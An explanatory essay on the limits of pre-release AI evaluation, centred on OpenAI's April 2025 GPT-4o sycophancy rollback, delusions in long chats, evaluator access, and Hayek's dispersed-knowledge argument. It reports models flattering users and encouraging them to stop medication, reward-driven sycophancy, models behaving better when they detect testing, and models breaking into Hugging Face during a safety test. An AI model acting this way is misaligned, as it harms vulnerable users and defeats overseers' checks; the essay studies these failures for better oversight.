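# How far centrally designed AI evaluations can anticipate failures that appear only in deployment

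## What AI evaluations are, who designs them and when they are run

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) run many of these tests before they release a new version, and government institutes and independent laboratories run more. Tests that inform the decision to release are called pre-deployment evaluations. A central evaluator, usually the developer but sometimes a regulator or a testing body, designs one set of tests for a system that many other people will use. It has to write them before most of those people have started using the system, and without knowing what they will want. The tests miss some failures, and the people who use the system are the first to notice them.

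### Model, product and setting

A model is the trained network itself, in effect a very large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output. Almost everyone uses a model through a product, which adds standing instructions (the system prompt), memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, and filters meant to stop harmful answers. The same model will behave differently if the system prompt changes. The product is also used in a particular setting, which includes who is using it, for what, and whether anyone checks the answer before acting on it.

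The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a bank that builds a customer assistant on someone else's model is only the deployer. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy systems they did not build.

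A test result applies to the version of a system that was tested, which may differ from every version people use. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's testing centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models is sensible if the aim is to learn what a model could do if misused, but the centre learns very little from it about how often the finished product, with its filters on, will give a nurse the wrong dose.

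### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fairly candidly the checks that the company's models go through. OpenAI has since promised changes, and other developers may follow a different order, but these kinds of check are common enough to be worth describing one by one.

Fixed test sets are the most familiar kind of evaluation. A test set is a collection of questions or tasks, all chosen in advance by the evaluator, with a way of scoring the answers. A widely shared test set is called a benchmark. OpenAI's own sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. A grader, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. This is easy in mathematics, but grading conduct takes judgement,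 so the resulting score depends partly on the grader's judgement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an OpenAI model do the grading under fixed instructions, and they caution that the failure rates they report are the outputs of that procedure, which may be imperfect.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the US testing centre, shows how a good test set is made. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale kept the questions from developers so that no model could have learned them beforehand. It then ran roughly 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best reaching about 67%. When models recognised a question as potentially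 harmful, they still answered it most of the time. Such a score can't by itself determine whether a model should be released. It gives a government one more tool for assessing models, but benchmarks become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it.

Safety evaluations often look much like other test sets, but a bad result can stop a launch. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and the company also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, it checked separately whether a release might enable cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also tested for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), but used these tests more to track progress than to block launches. The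 developer therefore decides, before anyone runs a test, which failures are bad enough to hold up a release. OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

In hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend time talking to the new model. They choose their cases as they go and judge the answers by taste and their knowledge of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Testers can notice problems that nobody had listed, which a fixed answer key doesn't allow. But when a decision has to be made, a tester's feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against good scores.

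In red teaming, staff or outsiders act as attackers and try to make a system fail. They change their approach when it does not work, and they count the system as having failed if they get the harmful result they sought. OpenAI uses red teams on its most capable models and on products with risky new features, and says the teams' findings have always been a factor in the final decision.

Once a candidate has passed the safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing its performance with the alternative's. Users now supply the test cases, but they can indicate what counts as a failure only by pressing a button. The developer looks at aggregate data on thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns, and treats a worse result on these metrics as a failure. If the results are good, the launch goes ahead.

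A staged release also starts with a small share of users, and the developer widens access if no serious problem appears. The launch has already begun, and the developer is looking for a reason to stop it. Users again supply the cases, and the developer's staff decide which complaints or odd signals count as a failure. The developer then widens access, pauses or returns to the earlier version. How much it can learn this way depends on how quickly it widens access. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, to all users over about a day, and needed two more days to conclude that something was wrong.

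### Two aims that need different evidence

Williams and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two goals of evaluation. Stress-testing examines how a model responds in situations that will almost never arise but where a failure would be severe. Estimation is meant to predict which failures will occur in ordinary use and how often.

A little arithmetic shows why a test that does well on one aim can be useless for the other. The prevalence of a failure is the share of conversations in which it occurs. One can write it as a sum over all the situations in which people use the system:

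prevalence = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it)

A stress test measures the second factor in situations the evaluator chose for their difficulty. Suppose a model fails on 30% of a set of hard prompts. If prompts like these make up one conversation in 10,000, they cause 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, and if they make up one in 100, they cause 300. The test score is the same in both cases, and more testing on the same prompts won't show how often users send prompts like them.

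An estimate of ordinary failure rates may also miss a rare catastrophe, because nobody in the sample tried to cause one. A few determined attempts are more useful for finding such failures than a large sample of normal use. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, covertly tested four released chatbots on attack planning. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing. The auditors agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that they had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. That hardly matters for a stress test, because one working bypass proves that a bypass exists. But the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real use, and the auditors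 did not present them as an estimate.

Williams and colleagues see three weaknesses in the usual tests when the aim is estimation. The tests may have poor coverage, leaving out situations that arise in use. Their prompts are a deliberately unrepresentative sample of what people type. Models also sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. As a remedy, the group proposes deployment simulation, which means replaying earlier users' conversations using the unreleased model.

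### Who evaluates, and what they can see

A developer testing its own model can examine the training data, unfinished versions and any records it keeps of how people used the previous model, while outside testers see only what the developer agrees to show them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, told Axios that as an outside tester, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Often several testers share one connection with a usage cap, so none of them can run a large evaluation in the time available. Chan attributes such problems to testers' dependence on developers.

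Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this cannot be enough, because a model may do harm inside the company long before its public release, and because much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, which evaluators cannot inspect if they receive only the model. Apollo is an evaluation company and stands to gain from deeper access, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

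The American and British government institutes also work by agreement. The American one is the centre mentioned above, which is part of the standards agency NIST and recently changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before and after release. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics also doubt its independence because its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources*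 (2026). In August the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had still not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check what counts as a failure in those tests.

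Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but is in a weaker position because the models come from abroad. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. The US had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on another newspaper's report. The British AI minister said that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said, in The Indian Express' *UK given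 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

Independent testers' access grew most in the autumn of 2026, when some of them moved into the developers' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower tier of access, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

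OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They receive access to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only "based on what each evaluation needs", according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models, a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and access "not comparable" to an employee's.

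OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but researchers noticed that the assessors received less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, Von Arx says, tell evaluators what they are missing, which is knowledge that test sets leave out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo may not publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships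 with the assessors.

Standards bodies write down how others should test or report, so they need no access to a model. One early example is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic excludes customer data, for good privacy reasons. An outside evaluator with some of the deepest access on offer therefore cannot look directly at how people use the product, and so lacks the first factor in the sum above. It must rely on the developer's figures for that factor or find a substitute.

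### The question

A deployment-only failure is one that occurs in use and that the evaluations run before release did not lead the evaluator to expect. This definition covers very different cases because it depends on which evaluations were run, not on which were possible. Some of these failures would have shown up in a cheap test that was not part of the launch process. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) when it shipped the GPT-4o update. Others would have taken a test that few can afford. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that making a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For some failures, there may be no possible test before release, because the facts needed to write it do not exist until people start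 using the system.

Counting the failures that evaluations missed therefore does little to show how well central evaluators can anticipate them. For each kind of failure, we need to ask whether a central evaluator could have foreseen it, what resources that would have taken, and whether the missing information could have come from anywhere except deployment.

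## What makes a failure appear only in deployment

### Untested and untestable

Whether a failure counts as deployment-only depends on which tests a company ran, so the same flaw can be a known defect at one company and a deployment-only failure at another that did not test for it. Testing might have caught a failure even if it appeared only in deployment.

Sycophancy is an example of a failure that could be tested for, but OpenAI had no test for it at launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

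A failure is untestable before release only if no evaluator could have written the test, however much money and access it had. The necessary facts may not exist yet, or they may be spread across too many people to collect in time. In many real cases, an evaluator could have written the test, but only if it had thought of the failure or had a hundred times the budget. How much one expects of central evaluators depends largely on whether one counts these cases as untestable.

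### Six causes

Six things can make a failure appear only in deployment, and several may contribute to the same failure. The distinctions between them matter because only some are problems of dispersed knowledge, meaning knowledge spread across many people, none of whom has all of it.

A failure may appear only in deployment because it is too rare to show up in an evaluation's sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, and the model might well answer it properly. An evaluator that knows what to look for can use a larger sample or deliberately write difficult cases, as OpenAI does, without needing information from outsiders.

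Sometimes the test leaves out the context that triggers the failure. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast a message from a user in love with it, and Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added a name for the chatbot and a mention of shared discoveries, Grok replied that it loved the user too. Knowledge of such context is dispersed among users, who each know their own history with the chatbot, while the evaluator has to guess at it. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes the guessing harder. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says OpenAI would now have to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use, which he considers almost impossible.

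Other failures appear only over long use or across many users. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with a long-running model that its own staff were using. It concluded that checking whether each action is allowed isn't enough, and that one must also check where the whole sequence is leading. The company paused the internal deployment and wrote new tests based on the incidents. The obstacle in such a case is duration more than dispersed knowledge, since the evidence may all be in a single log. Dispersed knowledge matters much more when a failure shows only across many users. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, imagine a bank whose algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each applicant knows only of their own refusal, so the pattern is visible only when many applications are compared.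 The bank could make that comparison itself, but only if it records race and decides to look.

A failure may also appear only in deployment because no test measured it. OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. A missing test is a problem of dispersed knowledge if nobody at the company has thought of the failure, since users may then be the first to know of it. But OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance before April 2025 and hadn't made their work part of the launch process, so in this case the test was missing because of the company's priorities.

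Testers may notice a failure but be unable to persuade decision-makers. Such a case fits the definition only loosely, because someone at the company expected the failure even though the company as a whole did not. The testers' knowledge may also be tacit, meaning they can tell that an answer is wrong but can't say why.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it will with customers. For example, it may refuse a dangerous request because an obviously invented company name in the prompt reveals the test. Dispersed knowledge doesn't cause this problem, although real conversations might help the evaluator write a more convincing test.

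### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Dai and colleagues cite much more serious complaints, including posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

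The trouble began in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In simplified form:

reward = a × (primary signal) + b × (thumbs signal) + other signals

Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal. If only the primary signal counts, the frank answer wins by 2 points. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but OpenAI believes the update similarly weakened the influence of the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and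 gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic, an effect that testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed.

OpenAI's review tested the combined model. The fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, generally gave good results, though none measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

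This result was a much weaker check than it seemed because it wasn't independent of the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users approved of, and the A/B test also measured user approval. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. More A/B testing of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The hands-on testers were the only reviewers who sensed a problem, and accounts differ on how clearly they expressed it. OpenAI writes that some of them felt the model was "slightly" off, that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts,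 somebody at the company knew something that the test scores did not reflect. If OpenAI's account is right, the company lost this tacit knowledge because nobody had turned it into a claim that could be weighed against the scores. If the employees are right, OpenAI had the diagnosis in writing and launched anyway, which would be considerably worse.

OpenAI says it launched the model because users who had tried it responded positively, and that this was the wrong decision. The decision is understandable, though. Lambert estimates that such a review produces hundreds of signals, nearly all of which were good in this case, and notes that new models often seem a little strange to testers. A company that stopped every release on a hunch would stop many good ones. Still, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. When a suspicion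 matches a known risk, it deserves a few days of targeted testing, which is much less disruptive than cancelling a release.

Commercial motives are harder to judge. Lambert considers the episode a simple training and evaluation error, and says the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about keeping users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success there. Both accounts could be right, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide to release it.

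Two of the six causes explain most of what happened: no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the testers' unease. Missing context may also have contributed, because OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The failure was not rare, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model recognised that it was being tested.

Dai and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that a developer needs reports from individual users, partly because it is hard to foresee all the ways people will use a system. I would give the episode less weight than they do.

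As Dai and colleagues note, sycophancy affected users of every kind, so a tester could find it without knowing anything about a particular user. Users' complaints carried more weight than the testers' unease because they were numerous and public. Dai and colleagues are more convincing about what public complaints miss. Sycophancy was easy to make funny or alarming in a post, but many serious flaws are harder to present that way, or affect only a small group.

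### Delusions that develop over weeks

The rollback did not end the sycophancy, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Had the company gone back further, it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had protested against a sudden change in a product they knew, but they were much less likely to protest against a chatbot that had already been too agreeable for a month.

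Some of the worst harm took weeks to develop. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation, that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat thought the man was having a manic episode with psychotic features. Many messages in such a chat might pass for enthusiasm about mathematics if read alone.

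OpenAI's leaders had an early warning in March 2025, when they received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company took two days to recognise the problem with HH, but it didn't publish its first estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania until late October, seven months after the emails. By November the Times had found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of the people had died. A support group had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Such collections can't show how common the problem is or how often the chatbot caused it.

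Dispersed knowledge explains only part of the delay. Families could see changes in a person's life that a transcript might not show, but the conversations themselves passed through OpenAI's systems. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. OpenAI and a team at MIT had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems. The researchers still suggested reminders to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, partly because some colleagues considered the study too small.

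Nicholls and colleagues have come closest to showing whether a test could have caught the delusions. One of the researchers played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed user who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and talked to an OpenAI model for 116 turns. The team then gave five models the same worrying messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored its risk from 0 to 3.

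GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the conversation grew. A test made up only of opening messages would have understated the danger of GPT-4o and missed the improvement in the other two. The experiment used only one invented user, usually took a single answer to each prompt, and tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024 instead of the more sycophantic versions of 2025. Its conversation was also far shorter than the hundreds or thousands of exchanges in some real cases. But it shows that a small team can test for this failure.

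It is less clear whether anyone could have written that test before GPT-4o's release. The researchers based Lee on published case reports and on advice from psychiatrists who had treated such patients, so their test depended on knowledge that came from deployment. The general danger was visible earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and she told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Microsoft's Bing chatbot had gone badly wrong in long conversations in 2023. A careful evaluator could have known to test long chats with vulnerable people, but would have had more trouble guessing what the delusions would be about, or that the chatbot would so often become part of them.

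OpenAI has since done a good deal of this testing. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In October it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that because such events are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure substantially.

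The October update reduced bad answers, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so about 89% fewer answers fell short. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers. These figures don't contradict one another, because the baselines and conversations differ, but the automated test showed the largest improvement. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

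Hospital records provide evidence independent of OpenAI. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their condition and blurred their sense of what was real. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) puts this at 0.013% of the centre's psychiatric patients. The study could find only cases where someone had recorded the patient's AI use, so it may well undercount. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that about 61% of these patients were in a first episode of psychosis. A safeguard that relied on a known history of psychosis would therefore have missed most of them.

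By May 2026 OpenAI was testing new models on simulated users who adapt to the chatbot's answers over a long conversation, and grading every answer instead of only the last. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports results similar to the previous model's and says it will investigate disparities between these tests and its online experiments. Outside research by Transluce, cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

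A person's delusion may also grow across many separate chats, none of which looks alarming alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those of harm to others. At that point, OpenAI had not extended the work to delusions.

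## Dispersed knowledge in economics, and whether the argument applies to AI failures

The idea of dispersed knowledge comes from a dispute over economic planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information, because it exists only in fragments held by different people. A central evaluator faces a similar difficulty, but the parts of Hayek's argument may not all apply to AI.

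In an invented example, a rural clinic buys an AI note-taker that listens to consultations and drafts the medical record. Every Monday and Thursday, a nurse drives round the outlying villages to give patients their medicines, which the staff call "rounds". A doctor says "twice, on rounds", meaning one dose at each visit. The note-taker writes "twice daily", so the record shows fourteen doses a week instead of two.

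### Hayek's argument

Hayek argues that knowledge of resources and preferences exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in many different minds. A planner who knew all of it could find the best use of resources by logic alone. Since no one does, information has to move between people. They could send everything they know to a central authority, or they could keep making their own decisions and receive just enough information from outside to coordinate them.

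In Hayek's view, which works better depends on the kind of knowledge. He admits that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, although someone still has to choose the experts. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. No theory of shipping contains the fact that a certain ship has room this week, just as no medical textbook contains the meaning of "rounds" at one clinic.

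Hayek argues that reporting such facts to planners would not solve the problem, because a central authority would have to work with statistics, and this sort of knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". A statistician compiling a total lumps together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. An accurate table of the region's spare cargo space, for example, is of little use to a shipper with timber to move on Friday.

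Circumstances also change quickly. By the time a board has heard about the half-empty ship and issued an order, the ship has probably left. If circumstances didn't change, a board could draw up one plan and keep to it. Hayek believes that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, such as when one supplier steps in for another that fails to deliver.

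Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who knows very little about the rest of the economy and relies on prices for the information he lacks. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Hayek gives no figures, but suppose the price rises from $10 to $14 a kilo. A canning company that could replace its tin with another material for the equivalent of $12 a kilo switches. A solder maker whose best substitute would cost the equivalent of $30 keeps buying tin. The canner's new orders then raise the price of the substitute, and other users of that material start to economise too.

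The remaining tin has gone to the users who would find it hardest to replace, although nobody listed the users and their substitutes. A planning board would have had to discover the $12 and the $30, which the two companies may not have worked out themselves until the price moved. The companies also didn't need to know why tin had become scarce, which Hayek thinks is very significant.

In 1945 Hayek was writing mostly about knowledge that somebody already has. His 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), goes further and describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise "remain unknown" or at least unused. In his account, competitors learn even which goods are scarce by trying things out. Hayek accepts that if nobody knows in advance what there is to discover, nobody can measure how much of it competition discovers. Similarly, a company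 that has learned of 50 AI failures from its users can't infer from this how many went unnoticed. Hayek also grants that discovery through the market has considerable costs.

### Five kinds of missing knowledge

An evaluator may lack a fact for several quite different reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about another.

The knowledge may be dispersed, as it is at the clinic. The doctor knows what "twice, on rounds" means, the nurse knows the days, and the pharmacist knows how many tablets leave the shelf each month. Each of them could state their part in a sentence. The remedy is to bring the parts together. A pharmacist who saw one patient's order grow sevenfold would only need to look at the note.

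Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle but couldn't say how he kept his balance. An experienced nurse may glance at a note and feel that it is wrong for this patient. She couldn't state her rule on a questionnaire, but an evaluator could show her a few hundred notes and record which ones she rejects.

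Other knowledge can be put into words, but conveying it takes time or money. Eric von Hippel (1994), in *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information sticky if it is expensive to move to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. He cites a study of 26 international technology transfers, in which moving the know-how accounted for 19% of a project's total cost on average and as much as 59%. The clinic's staff could explain their customs in an afternoon, but the evaluator would need an afternoon from every clinic, and von Hippel points out that nobody knows in advance which facts about a place of use will matter. His deliberately broad definition counts tacit knowledge as one cause of stickiness and also covers information that is expensive because its holder charges for it.

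Private information, in the economic sense used here, is information that its holder could easily share but may prefer to conceal. The clinic's manager might have found three wrong notes and kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit. This is a problem of incentives, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a paper on ethics in software companies, distinguishes it from dispersed knowledge. A developer may be willing to raise a concern and a manager willing to listen, but the decision may still be made without the relevant knowledge because each of them has only part of it. Rewarding people for speaking up would not solve this second problem.

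Finally, there are facts that nobody knows yet. Six months after the clinic installs the note-taker, its doctors notice that it handles shorthand well and begin to dictate in fragments, which leads to more errors. No survey before the purchase could have found this habit, because it didn't exist yet. An evaluator can learn about it only from real use or a trial that closely resembles it.

In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied how often such reasons apply in practice, though with factory machines instead of software. A computer manufacturer had built the two machines for its own plants. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. The researchers counted 27 problems that came to light or remained after installation, of which 22 had surprised both the designers and the users. For example, the placing machine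 sometimes failed on light yellow boards because its camera couldn't detect the metal pattern. Factory staff knew that boards varied in colour, but they had sent the designers green samples and didn't know that the colour mattered.

In 5 of the 22 cases, as with the yellow boards, the factory had the relevant information and the designers did not. In 7 cases, the information did not exist until after installation, mostly because users learned to work differently or wanted something new from the machine. In the remaining 10, the designers had the information but did not see its importance. For instance, they knew that factories put solder paste on the boards, but in the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead to avoid the rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid off the mounds of paste.

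The largest group therefore fits none of the five kinds, because the designers had the facts but didn't draw the inference. The study covers only two machines at one company. The designers and users had the same employer, and probably had less reason to hide things from each other than a software vendor and its customers do. The study's proportions may not hold for AI, but OpenAI's experience with sycophancy was similar in that its staff already knew of the risk.

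Von Hippel and Tyre explain why such inferences are difficult. A circuit board has countless properties, and its colour became relevant only when the engineers chose a particular camera and lighting. Likewise, the clinic's "rounds" are dangerous only because the note-taker converts the doctor's words into a standard schedule instead of copying them exactly. The clinic's staff don't know this, so they have no reason to mention their rounds.

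### Testing the argument on AI evaluation

Several authors have applied Hayek to AI or to software. Daron Acemoglu (2023) asks whether AI could make central planning work, and Gogoll asks why developers overlook ethical problems. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how AI will change the control of companies. The following application to AI evaluation is a reconstruction that neither Hayek nor these authors put forward.

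The claim that knowledge is scattered applies well to AI failures. Gogoll distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing where and how people will use it, and notes that software companies usually divide the two between different roles. With the note-taker, the developer knows how the system works, the clinic knows how it is used, and the failure arises from the combination. In this respect the evaluator's problem is harder than Hayek's, because the shipper can spot an opportunity from what he already knows, whereas neither the developer nor the clinic alone can foresee the wrong dose.

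Hayek's point about statistics applies less well to AI. His planners would have received totals, but a chatbot's developer may have the full text of its conversations. If that text preserves the differences that matter, a central evaluator could find them with enough patience or a capable model to do the reading.

A transcript often leaves out what the user was trying to do and what happened afterwards. The clinic's transcript contains the words "twice, on rounds" and a draft that reads "twice daily". A grader who has never heard of the rounds would probably pass it, because the transcript doesn't show what the doctor meant or how many tablets the patient took. Calculating a failure rate also reintroduces aggregation, because the grader must sort conversations into categories such as "medication correctly recorded", and this one would go into the wrong category.

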